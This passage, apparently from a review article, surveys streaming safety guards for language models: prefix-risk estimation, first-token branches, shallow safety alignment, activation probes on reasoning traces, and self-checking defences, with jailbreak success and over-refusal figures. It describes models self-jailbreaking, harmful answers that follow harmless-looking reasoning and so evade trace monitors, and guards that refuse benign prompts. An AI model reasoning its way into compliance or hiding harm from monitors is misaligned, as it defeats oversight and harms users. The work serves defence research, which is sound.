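When half the prompts are malicious and fewer than one response in 25 is harmful, the prompt and response labels can't agree much. Even if every harmful response had come from a malicious prompt, agreement would have been 50.7% and kappa about 0.065. The observed value is close to that maximum, so it doesn't show that the prompt is nearly useless for predicting the response.

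The published totals are enough to reconstruct roughly how the pairs divide:

| | Harmful response | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompt | about 1,490 | about 20,730 |
| Benign prompt | about 50 | about 19,680 |

About 97% of the harmful responses answered malicious prompts. Malicious prompts drew a harmful response 6.7% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for benign prompts. But if a guard blocked every malicious prompt, about 93% of the responses it prevented would have been harmless. The prompt label therefore catches most harmful responses but has low precision, which kappa doesn't show because it combines both kinds of error in one number.

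Kappa also depends on the share of cases that are harmful. Mishra and colleagues had people check 1,050 pairs, and on those pairs the prompt label and the Gemini label agreed with a kappa of 0.27. Gemini labelled 163 of them harmful, about four times the share in the whole corpus, which makes a higher kappa possible.

The label "malicious" is also ambiguous, because Mishra and colleagues took their prompts from four public sources that use it in two ways. In AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful instructions, it means that the request is harmful, while in the deepset and xTRam1 datasets it means that the prompt is an injection, a text that tries to override the developer's instructions to the model. The fourth source, Chatbot Arena, supplied only benign prompts. Of the 3,178 malicious prompts, 2,658 (84%) are injections. An injection might only try to make a translation tool tell a joke. If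 the model obeys, the developer has a security problem, but the response may contain nothing harmful.

So comparing two different kinds of label explains part of the gap, but not all of it. The 520 AdvBench prompts account for about 3,640 responses. Even if all 1,535 harmful responses in the corpus had come from these prompts, more than half of the responses to them would still have been safe. Models refuse many clearly harmful requests, and a prompt label doesn't show whether the model refused.

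*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) found a similar gap without injection labels. Trained annotators at Microsoft wrote 1,250 prompts about hate, sex, violence and self-harm, at severities from safe to high. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each one with content filters off, and annotators rated the prompt and the response separately on the same scale. The response was less severe than the prompt in 61% of cases, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3%. Using a harmful prompt to predict a harmful response would have given a precision of 12.8% and a recall of 77.3%.

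The missed 22.7% are 32 harmful responses to prompts that the annotators had rated safe. Most were mild, with 29 at the lowest severity level above safe and none at the highest. In some cases the model added harmful detail that nobody had asked for. Hu and colleagues define harm by content, so these responses count as harmful. Mishra and colleagues would probably not count many of them, because their interaction label requires compliance with a malicious intent, which a benign prompt usually lacks. That may be one reason why malicious prompts account for 97% of the harmful responses in their corpus but only 77% in this one.

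Neither corpus gives the rate of harm in everyday use. Hu and colleagues designed their prompts to cover every category and severity, and Mishra and colleagues chose a mix in which half the prompts are malicious. The two teams also used different models and judges. In both corpora, most harmful prompts led to responses that the labellers considered safe.

### Prefix risk

An interaction label describes one response, but a model that samples its tokens can refuse a request at noon and comply with it at five past. Prefix risk takes this into account. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, define it as the probability that the model, continuing from its current state, will produce an unsafe full response. If *x* is the prompt, $S_k$ the state after *k* tokens, *L* the model, *R* the full response and *J* a judge that returns 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, then

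$$C_k = P(J(R) = 1 \mid x, S_k) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim L(\cdot \mid x, S_k)}[J(R)]$$

The right-hand side is an expectation, the average verdict over all the ways the model might continue, weighted by their probabilities. At *k* = 0, prefix risk is a forecast about a prompt and a model, equal to the share of the model's responses to that prompt that would be unsafe. After the last token, nothing is left to predict, so the risk is an interaction label, the judge's verdict of 0 or 1 on the finished response.

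Between those points, the risk at one step is the average of the possible risks at the next:

$$C_k = \sum_v P(v \mid x, S_k)\, C_{k+1}(v)$$

Here *v* stands for each token that could come next. Suppose a model has a 25% chance of starting with "Sure", after which 80% of its responses are unsafe, and a 75% chance of starting with "Sorry", after which none are. Before the model starts, the risk of an unsafe response is 0.25 × 0.80, or 20%. After the first token, the risk is either 80% or zero.

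This also means that a guard that estimated the risk perfectly would still make mistakes. If it stopped every response when the risk reached 60%, 40% of the responses it stopped would have ended safely. Training the guard further cannot remove these errors, because the outcome still depends on tokens the model hasn't generated. The guard can only wait for more tokens, which means acting later.

Nobody can average over every possible continuation, so Huang and colleagues estimate the risk by sampling. They take a prefix, let the model finish it 16 times, judge each full response and calculate the share that is unsafe. Say that 4 of the 16 are unsafe. The estimate is then 25%, with a standard error of

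$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{16}} \approx 0.11$$

A 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 50%, so this prefix could be fairly safe or could lead to harm about half the time. Sixteen safe continuations would also be weak evidence, because a prefix with a true risk of 10% would produce that result nearly one time in five. Halving the standard error requires four times as many continuations.

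Huang and colleagues measured the sampling error by comparing estimates from smaller samples with estimates from 128 continuations, using ten-token prefixes from Qwen3-8B. With 16 continuations, the estimates typically differed by about 7 percentage points, and 3.6% of the prefixes received a different safe or unsafe verdict. With 32 continuations, these figures fell to about 5 points and 2.8%. The typical error is smaller than in the example above, presumably because many prefixes have a risk close to 0 or 1, where samples vary less. Estimates are noisiest for prefixes with a risk near the middle of that range, where a guard's judgment matters most.

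### Whose continuations?

*Predict, Don't React* defined essentially the same quantity four months before ProbGuard appeared in August 2026, and called it expected future harmfulness. For ProbGuard, Huang and colleagues let each model finish its own prefixes, whereas the earlier paper's guard, StreamGuard, learned from continuations by a pool of four Llama and Qwen models, with four samples from each. The pooled figure is useful for a guard that has to work with any model, but it describes the average behaviour of the pool rather than that of any one model.

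The choice of model used to generate continuations affects the guard's performance. When the StreamGuard team used only continuations from Llama 3 8B, the resulting guard flagged 93.8% of a set of unsafe responses by the end of the first unsafe passage, compared with 85.9% when they used only continuations from Qwen2.5 7B. A prefix's risk depends on the model that continues it. An excuse that leads to a harmful answer in one model may come before a refusal in another, as it often did after Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B. The risk also depends on the sampling settings, because a model that picks its tokens more randomly will produce unlikely continuations more often.

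### How ProbGuard estimates the risk

Sampling 16 continuations at every step would be too slow for a live chat, so Huang and colleagues trained a guard to predict the result. They used 3,000 harmful prompts and prefixes of 5 to 15 tokens from three models: Qwen3-8B, Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B. For each prefix, they sampled 16 continuations of up to 512 tokens. CalibEval, a small judge model they trained for the purpose, scored the continuations, and the average score was the guard's training target.

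Most text guards read only the tokens that the model picked. ProbGuard also takes account of the tokens it nearly picked. At each step it uses the 50 most likely tokens and their probabilities. A token is represented inside a language model by a list of numbers called an embedding, and ProbGuard averages the embeddings of the 50 candidates, weighted by their probabilities:

$$z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} \bar{p}_{i,j}\, e_{i,j}$$

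Here $e_{i,j}$ is the embedding of candidate *j* at step *i*, and $\bar{p}_{i,j}$ is its probability after rescaling so that the 50 probabilities add up to 1. Models split text into tokens differently, so ProbGuard first converts each candidate back into text and then into its own tokens. It needs the model's output probabilities but not its internal activations, so one guard can serve several models.

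Huang and colleagues' main test used two measures of calibration, which is whether a predicted risk of 30%, for example, matches an actual risk of about 30%. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the sampled risk. For expected calibration error, they sorted the predictions into ten bands and compared the average prediction with the average sampled risk in each. Lower is better for both. The table gives Brier scores after ten tokens, first for ProbGuard's eight-billion-parameter version and then for the best of 13 other methods.

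| Model writing the response | PKU prompts | WildGuard prompts | SEval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.014 / 0.115 | 0.022 / 0.117 | 0.056 / 0.211 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.023 / 0.088 | 0.033 / 0.084 | 0.069 / 0.134 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.004 / 0.010 | 0.012 / 0.039 | 0.027 / 0.070 |

ProbGuard had the best Brier score in all nine comparisons and the lowest expected calibration error in eight. In the ninth (Llama3-8B on SEval), a probe called ShieldHead had a slightly lower calibration error, contrary to the abstract's claim that ProbGuard was best calibrated throughout. A Brier score of 0.014 corresponds to a typical error of about 12 percentage points. Perhaps a third of the squared error comes from the targets, which are also estimates from 16 samples.

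The comparison somewhat favors ProbGuard. It was trained to predict this quantity on different prompts from the same three datasets, while many of its competitors were trained to label text as safe or unsafe. A Llama Guard score of 0.9 for a prefix doesn't mean that 90% of the continuations will be harmful, so the poor fit between its scores and the sampled risks is unsurprising.

Most of ProbGuard's improvement seems to come from training a guard on prefix risk, not from using probability-weighted averages as input. Huang and colleagues also trained a version that used ordinary tokens. On the PKU prompts, its Brier score for Qwen3-8B was 0.016, almost as good as ProbGuard's 0.014 and far better than the best competitor's 0.115. The difference was larger for Llama3-8B, where the ordinary-token version scored 0.029 and ProbGuard scored 0.023, so including the candidate tokens that the model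 didn't pick does help somewhat.

### Stopping attacks after ten tokens

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the guard could stop jailbreaks. They took 200 harmful prompts, half from AdvBench and half from HarmBench, applied six kinds of attack and let Qwen3-8B respond. Each guard had to decide after ten tokens. GPT-5 judged whether the attacks had succeeded.

| Defence | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, HarmBench |
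|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 37.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| ProbGuard, 8 billion parameters | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| ProbGuard, 0.6 billion parameters | 2.8% | 2.8% |

These are averages over the six attacks. For any single attack on either set, the larger ProbGuard let through at most one prompt in 100. Llama Guard 3 was the best of the other defences overall, and it differed from ProbGuard by about 20 responses out of 1,200.

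But every prompt in this test was harmful. A guard that stopped every response after ten tokens would have scored a perfect 0%, so the test can't distinguish a guard that recognises risky prefixes from one that stops too readily. Huang and colleagues chose each guard's threshold on separate data by maximising F1, which discourages such extremes, but they don't report how often the guards raised false alarms on benign prompts. The main results give false positive rates only for CalibEval (5.8%) and three other judges of complete responses. The 3,000 training prompts were all harmful too, so it is unclear how ProbGuard would treat ordinary requests.

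StreamGuard's largest version wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe responses in XSTest-Resp, a set with many harmless answers that use alarming words. The test is deliberately hard, so the rate in normal conversation could be lower. The lack of a comparable figure for ProbGuard matters because stopping a response after ten tokens is justified only if the method rarely stops safe responses, as well as keeping the attack success rate low.

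### What lies behind the first token

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, measured prefix risk at the earliest possible point, after one token. They call each possible first token a branch. The risk of branch *v* for prompt *x* is the probability of a harmful response if the model has to begin with that token and then continues as usual:

$$h_x(v) = P(J(Y) = 1 \mid X = x, Y_1 = v)$$

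This is $C_1$ in the notation of Huang and colleagues. Zhou and Wang estimated it for 100 harmful requests and three recent models, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B. For each request, they forced the model to start with each of its 100 most likely first tokens and sampled 100 continuations per token. This takes up to 10,000 responses per request, which is practical for research but not for live traffic.

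They selected the requests that looked safe, meaning that none of the 100 continuations from the model's most likely first token was harmful. Then they checked whether any of the other 99 first tokens led to harmful continuations at least half the time. Such a token existed for 53.1% of these apparently safe requests with Gemma 3, 68.1% with Gemma 4 and 34.5% with Qwen3.8.

These figures are less alarming than they sound, because a model may almost never choose the 80th most likely opening. Weighting each opening by its probability gives a better idea of what users would encounter. For Gemma 4, with no attack on the prompt, the average risk across the 100 openings was 14.2% when all of them counted equally, but 3.5% when weighted by probability. The weighted figure is close to the prefix risk before the response begins, because that risk is also a probability-weighted average, as in the "Sure"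 and "Sorry" example.

Still, the measurements suggest that the usual way of labeling data can be misleading. It records an interaction as safe if the model refuses once, but the model may have been one unlikely token away from complying. This is a reason for a guard to check the opening of the current response rather than rely on how the model answered the same prompt before.

### Safety training and the first few tokens

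The opening has so much influence partly because of how developers have trained models to refuse. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama-2 and Gemma models before and after safety training. The training had changed their token probabilities mainly at the first few positions of a response. At later positions, the models behaved much as they had before safety training. If a model didn't refuse at the start of a response, there was little to stop it from continuing harmfully.

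A prefix can also make a response safer. When Qi and colleagues made the base Llama-2 model, which had no safety training, begin its responses to harmful instructions with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The model had learned from ordinary text that people who start by declining seldom go on to help. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect by making such openings more likely.

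They suggest that the training data encouraged this shortcut, since people rarely write examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal halfway through. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds an explanation based on how the model learns. Once a refusal has begun, the model can already predict the rest of it fairly well, so it learns little from the later tokens.

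Qi and colleagues studied models from 2024, and more recent work shows that safety training can go deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training schedule with a standard method on three models. Between tokens 20 and 100, the staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that its safety training changed reasoning models' output on safety prompts throughout the reasoning and the answer, but had little effect on their output on general prompts. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, but cites Qi and colleagues for this.

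The depth of a model's safety training affects how well a guard can predict harm from an early prefix. If the training is shallow, the risk should change sharply within the first few tokens and then stay near its new level, because the model seldom turns back. A model with deeper training can still recover from a bad start, so a high risk at token ten is less likely to mean a harmful response. Zhang and colleagues developed Self-ReSET to train models to recover in this way. A guard that learned its risk estimates from the model before such training would probably overestimate the danger afterwards and interrupt responses that the model was about to correct.

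## What the model's reasoning and internal states show before the answer

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer begins, so a guard that reads the trace or the model's activations can act much earlier than one that waits for the answer. Self-jailbreaking seems to call for such a guard, because the reasoning appears to turn from caution to compliance partway through. But in June 2026 a team at Princeton University reported that a model's activations just after its reasoning begins often predict whether it will refuse.

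### A forecast from the first thinking token

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora tested four open-weight reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, and 6,750 harmless prompts, mostly from tests designed to provoke mistaken refusals. A final answer counted as a refusal if at least three of four guard models labelled it as one.

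The probe was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. Its input was the final-layer activation at the first token of the reasoning trace, compressed to 100 numbers. On prompts it was not trained on, the probe separated refusals from compliance with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful or harmless. Pooling both kinds of prompt raised the AUROC to between 0.90 and 0.97, probably because telling harmful requests from harmless ones is then enough to improve the score. The probe's balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of refusals and compliant answers it classified correctly, was between 76% and 88%, compared with 50% for guessing.

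As a control, Ri and colleagues trained a similar classifier on the text of the first token alone. Its AUROC on the mixed prompts was about 0.5 (chance level) for three of the models and 0.60 for GPT-OSS-20B. These low scores are unsurprising because opening words vary so little. In a later study, for example, a DeepSeek model typically began its traces with "Okay, so I'm", regardless of what it went on to do.

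A stricter control would be a classifier that reads the whole prompt, because the activation at the first thinking token reflects everything in the prompt. Ri and colleagues also placed probes at 20 positions along the prompt. The signal was weak for most of the prompt and rose sharply at the last few positions, before the model had generated anything. So the probe mainly predicts how a particular model will treat a particular prompt. It could still distinguish two models that treat the same prompt differently, which a prompt guard can't do.

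The probe also predicts whether the model will refuse, not whether its answer will be harmful. Qwen3-8B complied with 85.7% of the WildJailbreak prompts in this study. Mao and colleagues counted only unsafe answers and measured a rate of 41.4% for the same model with its reasoning switched on. The judges and samples differ, but many of the compliant answers were probably harmless. A guard that stopped every response for which the probe predicted compliance would also stop these harmless answers.

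### How soon the outcome settles

Ri and colleagues then asked how much the rest of the trace matters. For each prompt they sampled eight traces and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From every shortened trace they sampled eight final answers. If $q_{m,B}$ is the share of refusals among the eight answers from trace *m* cut at length *B*, then

$$\text{Continuation variance}(B) = \mathbb{E}_m[4\,q_{m,B}(1 - q_{m,B})]$$

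The factor of 4 makes the largest possible value 1, which occurs when half the answers are refusals. If all eight answers agree, the value is 0. If seven of the eight are refusals, it is 4 × 0.875 × 0.125, or about 0.44. If a fair coin decided each answer, the value would average 0.875 rather than 1, because eight tosses seldom split evenly.

After 20% of the trace, the average was below 0.2 in all four models, and it fell further as the prefix grew. An average of 0.2 could mean that four in five prefixes each led to the same outcome every time, while the fifth led to either outcome equally often, so in a minority of traces the outcome may be settled later.

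Comparing the variance with that of a fair coin can also exaggerate the influence of the reasoning. Qwen3-8B complied with about 91% of the harmful and harmless prompts combined. If every prompt had the same 9% chance of a refusal, the variance would average about 0.3 even if the reasoning had no influence. The measured values are still lower than 0.3, but by much less than they are below the fair coin's 0.875.

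A live guard can't locate the 20% point of a trace because the total length is unknown until the trace ends. It would have to use a fixed number of tokens or a probe that estimates how settled the outcome is.

Ri and colleagues also checked whether the outcome changes when the reasoning seems to switch between refusal and compliance. They sampled four reasoning traces for each of 500 prompts and had three language models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the traces, depending on the model, contained at least one switch.

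For each switch, Ri and colleagues cut the trace before and after it and sampled 100 final answers from each cut. They called the outcome locked if at least 95% of the answers sampled before the switch were on the same side. About 74% of the switches began from a locked outcome. Between 71% and 92% of all switches produced no statistically significant change in the share of refusals, and they call these switches performative. In Qwen3-8B, a trace contained 1.2 switches on average, but only 0.1 that measurably changed the outcome.

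Some of the "performative" switches may have had effects too small to detect. With 100 answers on each side, a rise in refusals from 50% to 60% would usually not be statistically significant. Of the switches that did have a significant effect, 87% to 98% moved the answers in the same direction as the reasoning, towards refusal when it turned cautious or towards compliance when it turned permissive.

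### Can the reasoning still overturn an early judgment?

If the outcome is usually settled early, many of the arguments for helping that a model makes during self-jailbreaking may come after it is already set to comply, even though they appear to cause the compliance.

Differences in models and prompts explain only part of the disagreement. Ri and colleagues used finished models and mostly adversarial prompts, unlike Yong and Bach. But Mao and colleagues also ran Qwen3-8B on WildJailbreak, so studies on both sides of the disagreement used the same model and the same source of prompts.

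Most of the conflict disappears if we distinguish recognising that a request is harmful from intending to refuse it. A model can write that a request is illegal while its activations already favour compliance. Yong and Bach found something like this in s1.1-7B, whose compliance score was high at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any excuse. Mao and colleagues would still count such a trace as self-jailbreaking, because their definition depends on what the model writes and does, not on whether it was ever likely to refuse.

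Even if a model's state at the first token predicts that it will write an excuse, the excuse might still be what makes it comply. In a steering experiment, Yong and Bach altered s1.1-7B's activations just after an excuse and the model refused more often, which shows that at least one model could still refuse at that point. The minority of switches with a measurable effect suggests that ordinary reasoning sometimes changes the outcome without steering.

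Continuation variance also provides little information about the opening of the trace. It compares answers that share a prefix, so two traces for the same prompt could lead to opposite outcomes and both score 0. The first fifth of a 1,000-token trace can hold several sentences, which is enough to identify a danger and justify ignoring it. When Ri and colleagues compared 32 answers with reasoning to 32 without for each prompt, the majority verdict changed for 3% to 30% of the prompts, depending on the model and prompt set, though no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests.

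A harder result to fit in comes from Yin and colleagues' *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025). As Ri and colleagues summarise it, many poorly aligned reasoning models recognise harmful prompts and show a strong internal tendency to refuse through most of the trace, and then this tendency drops sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Ri and colleagues measured something different, namely how far apart the activations of refusing and complying traces are at each point *t* of the trace:

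$$J(t) = \frac{\lVert \mu_R(t) - \mu_C(t) \rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\, \Sigma_W(t)}$$

Here $\mu_R$ and $\mu_C$ are the average activations for the two outcomes, and the denominator is the total variation within the two groups. The separation was high at the first token, low through the middle and high again at the end. Ri and colleagues found the same pattern in five other models, including two derived from DeepSeek-R1.

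Both findings could be true of the same model. Traces that end in compliance might score high on a general measure of refusal until late in the reasoning, yet differ from other traces in ways that a probe trained on the outcome can detect. No published test has applied both measures to the same traces. In the models that Yin and colleagues describe, a guard that relied on a probe for the general tendency to refuse would give false reassurance until the last moment.

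### Changing the outcome with one early token

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *REACT*, tested whether a model's early activations affect the safety of its response or only predict it. They edited the activations once, early in the reasoning, and then let the model continue. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They computed the average difference in activations between safe and unsafe responses to the same prompts, using 170 pairs, and adjusted the resulting direction to make safe continuations more likely and unsafe ones less likely. They then added it to the activations in one layer at the third token of the reasoning.

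On 273 StrongREJECT prompts, the share of outputs in which both the trace and the answer were safe rose from 29% to 82%. On 450 prompts from another collection of harmful requests, it rose from 47% to 75%.

Zhang and colleagues then moved the same edit along the trace while keeping its size fixed. On StrongREJECT, it raised the share of safe outputs by 55 percentage points at the second token, 49 at the third and 27 at the fifth, but only 8 to 12 from the seventh to the ninth. Over the opening tokens, a probe for unsafe outputs became more accurate as the edit became less effective. The probe's AUROC was 0.65 when it read only the prompt, 0.71 at the third token and 0.75 at the fifth.

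Nearly all of the improvement came from changing one word. In 94% of the StrongREJECT comparisons, editing the activations changed the next token from "I" to "the", so a trace that would have begun "Okay, so I'm" began "Okay, so the". Changing only that token, without editing the activations, produced about 98% of the improvement. When the team edited the activations but forced the model to keep its original next token, the improvement disappeared.

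This is strong evidence that the opening of a trace can decide the outcome, even when the words are innocuous. A guard that read the text would have no basis for flagging "I". The evidence also shows why a probe at the first token can't be perfect, because in this model a chance choice a few tokens later could still make the response safe or unsafe.

The probe scores in this experiment are well below the 0.84 to 0.95 that Ri and colleagues reported. Zhang and colleagues predicted unsafe outputs rather than refusals, used a different model and tested the probe on only 272 StrongREJECT prompts, all harmful. They tried the edit on Qwen3-8B too, which already gave safe outputs roughly 80% of the time. In a single run on StrongREJECT, the edit improved safety by about 6 points at the first token and worsened it by about 5 points at the fifth, so the large gains may depend on a weakly protected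 model.

The edit raised refusals on 500 ordinary instructions from 5.3% to 10.7% when it was applied to every request. Zhang and colleagues avoided this with a gate, a second linear classifier that reads the activations and allows the edit only when the request looks harmful. With the gate, refusals were 5.4%. But the 500 instructions were short, general tasks, and harmless questions about poisons or weapons would be a much harder test of the gate.

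### Following a probe through the trace

In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) aimed to predict whether a model's answer would be harmful before the answer began. They recorded a probe's score at every token of the prompt and the reasoning trace, and called the resulting curve a probe trajectory. They tested a DeepSeek-R1 descendant, four Qwen3 models and two Gemma 4 models.

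A score from one token proved unreliable. It moved by 0.26 on average between neighbouring tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team therefore pooled the activations. A small network first turns the activation at token *i* into a list of numbers $z_i$. At token *t*, the probe then uses the highest value that each of those numbers has reached so far:

$$\bar{z}_t = \max_{1 \le i \le t} z_i$$

This lets the probe keep evidence from an earlier passage after the trace moves to other content. The harm score can still fall, because a high value in some positions of the list lowers it.

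With this pooling, a probe trained on a model's own labelled outputs reached an AUROC of 0.96 on the WildGuard test set, averaged over the seven models, compared with 0.86 when it used only the last token. The best of the three language models that read the text of the trace averaged 0.82. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on the same model's outputs, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the activations hold information that is hard to find in the text.

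It is less clear that this information is about the model's intentions. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also trained a probe on ready-made examples of harmful and harmless text, using a template to ask the model whether each text was harmful. This probe averaged 0.92 even though it was not trained on the model's own decisions. Much of the signal may therefore come from harmful material in the prompt and the trace, and only a smaller part from signs that the model is about to comply.

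The team computed features of the curve, such as its average, trend, peaks and change at the boundary between prompt and reasoning, and trained a second classifier on them. This helped most where the original probe had failed to generalize to new data. For Gemma 4 12B on the Aegis test set, the original probe scored 0.31, worse than guessing. The second classifier scored 0.80 when trained on the original data and 0.93 when trained on Aegis data. The gains were small where the probe already worked well, and for Qwen3-4B on Aegis the score fell slightly, from 0.88 to 0.86, when the second classifier was trained without Aegis data.

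These scores use the complete trace, so they show that a guard could act before the answer but not how many tokens of reasoning it needs. The average curves for safe and harmful outcomes began to separate where the prompt ends and the reasoning starts, which fits the early signal that Ri and colleagues found. But averages can separate early even while many individual curves still overlap.

### When the trace and the answer disagree

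A guard that reads only the text of the trace relies on harmful reasoning leading to a harmful answer and harmless reasoning to a harmless one. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset, one was harmful and the other was not. When a harmful answer followed a safe-looking trace, the simple probe and the trajectory classifier each detected only about 40% of the harmful answers at a false positive rate of 5%.

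In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied such disagreements in 15 reasoning models, giving each about 41,000 prompts. Two language models scored every trace and answer from 1 to 5 on 20 kinds of harm, including physical harm, fraud and misinformation. A trace or answer counted as unsafe if its two scores for any kind of harm averaged at least 4.

The team calls it a leak when an unsafe trace comes before a safe answer. In one example, a user asks how to cook poison into food to kill someone. The model GLM-Z1-9B considers types of poison, dosage and ways to mask the taste, then refuses and suggests a crisis line. In an escape, a harmless-looking trace comes before an unsafe answer. When a user asks for recipes that could exist in the video game *Half-Life 2*, the same model reasons about the game's setting and sorts its ideas into categories such as medical supplies and combat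 items. Its answer then gives instructions for a Molotov cocktail and a pipe bomb.

| Model | Leaks | Escapes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 3.05% | 0.63% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.57% | 1.69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.84% | 0.79% |
| Gemini-Pro-3.1 | 0.49% | 0.20% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 0.08% | 0.11% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.02% | 0.03% |

The percentages are shares of all prompts, including many for which no model produced anything seriously harmful. For the DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, 0.79% is still more than 300 harmful answers that a guard reading only the trace would probably have missed. The rates are lower than those of Chrabąszcz and colleagues partly because a score of 4 is a high threshold. The threshold also creates some disagreements, since a trace that scores 3.5 followed by an answer that scores 4 counts as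 an escape even though the two are almost equally harmful.

Whether a guard should stop the model at a leak depends on who can read the trace. If users can see it or other software receives it, the dangerous details are already exposed and the guard is right to stop the model. If nobody outside the company sees it, stopping the model replaces a considered refusal with a block and may count as a false alarm. Escapes are worse for this kind of guard because no threshold on the harmfulness of the trace will catch an answer whose trace looks ordinary, so another check has to read the answer as the model writes it.

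### Asking the model to judge its own text

Another approach uses the model's own judgment of what it has written. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, noticed that jailbroken models sometimes add a disclaimer after giving harmful instructions. Their method, SafeProbing, tests for this tendency before the disclaimer appears. At selected points it takes the unfinished answer, adds the words "Note that this is" in a side calculation that the user never sees, and measures how readily the model would continue with "illegal and unethical". If the tokens of that phrase are $d_1, \dots, d_n$, the score is the average surprise:

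$$L = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(d_i \mid \text{prompt, answer so far, ``Note that this is''}, d_1, \dots, d_{i-1})$$

A low score means that the model assigns the disclaimer a relatively high probability. Zhao and colleagues set the threshold at 2.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% per token. If the score drops below the threshold at any check, the system stops the answer and returns a fixed refusal. The method works without extra training, but it works better with a copy of the model lightly fine-tuned to widen the gap between the scores of harmful and harmless text.

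Across seven kinds of jailbreak, the share of safe outputs rose from 31% to 95% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 12% to 98% for a Mistral model of similar size. The timing of the checks made a large difference for the Qwen model. Against an attack called AutoDAN-Turbo, 27% of its outputs were safe with no defence, 29% with a single check after the full answer, and 93% with checks at a random 5% of the tokens. The difference was smaller for Mistral, at 87% with a check at the end and 99% with checks during the answer.

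This signal is strongest right after the model writes something unsafe and fades as the answer continues. So SafeProbing mostly detects harm that has just begun and does little to predict it. It can still limit the harm, but some harmful text may reach the user unless the operator holds back the most recent tokens.

Zhao and colleagues counted mistaken refusals on the harmless XSTest prompts. The trained version of their system wrongly refused 18 with Qwen and 11 with Mistral, compared with 165 and 193 for RobustAligned, a method that deletes random parts of the prompt and checks whether the model still answers. In the untrained version, raising the threshold that controls how readily the system acts from 2.0 to 2.5 increased mistaken refusals from 23 to 38 for Qwen and tripled them from 17 to 51 for Mistral.

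Phan, Li and Lei (2025), in *Think Twice, Generate Once*, ask the model directly whether its response is harmful. Their method, Progressive Self-Reflection, pauses the model every 32 tokens and has it complete a sentence about whether the text so far is harmless or harmful. If "harmful" is the more probable word, the system goes back to the last prefix that passed and tries again, or returns a safe reply. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful prompts, this lowered the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 77.5% to 5.9%, while a single check lowered it to 11.1%. Scores on tests of summarising, mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed.

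The method fails when the model doesn't recognise the harm. CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises requests as programming tasks, still succeeded 60.5% of the time against the same model with checks throughout the response, down from 96.4%. Phan and colleagues also point out that a choice between two words is crude, and that every extra check slows the response. They reduce the delay with a small network that uses the model's activations to estimate how many checks a request needs.

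### Interrupting the reasoning with a reminder

Both of these methods stop or rewrite text that the model itself considers harmful. SafeRemind instead interrupts the reasoning when the model seems most sure of its next word. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, divided traces into segments and found that questions such as "Does this request violate safety policies?" were common before safe answers and nearly absent before unsafe ones. The model's uncertainty tended to be low just before it wrote such a question. They measured uncertainty as entropy:

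$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of each possible next token *v*. If one token has a probability of 90% and another 10%, the entropy is about 0.33, while an even choice between two tokens gives 0.69. SafeRemind calculates this at the end of each line of reasoning. If the result is below 0.5, it inserts a reminder to reconsider whether the request is harmful.

Kim and colleagues interpret low entropy as marking the point where the model has locked in its decision. This is a weaker sense of "locked in" than the one Ri and colleagues tested by sampling answers, because a model can be certain of its next word without having decided whether to help. Average entropy was only modestly lower before the questions (1.30) than before the other kinds of segment (1.47).

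In a DeepSeek-R1 descendant with 7 billion parameters, the reminders raised the share of safe answers on JailbreakBench from 53% to 90%. They also raised refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 4.4% to 19.2%, measured by searching for typical refusal phrases. For example, the model now avoided a question about what kind of drug crack is. Putting a reminder in every trace, regardless of entropy, made all the JailbreakBench answers safe but raised refusals of harmless prompts to 31.6%. It also lowered the score on a mathematics test from 88.4% to 79.6%, compared with 86.2% when the reminders were timed by entropy.

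Ri and colleagues tested versions of Progressive Self-Reflection and SafeRemind on their own harder prompts. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by the over-refusal rate.

| Model | No added method | Progressive Self-Reflection | SafeRemind |
|---|---|---|---|
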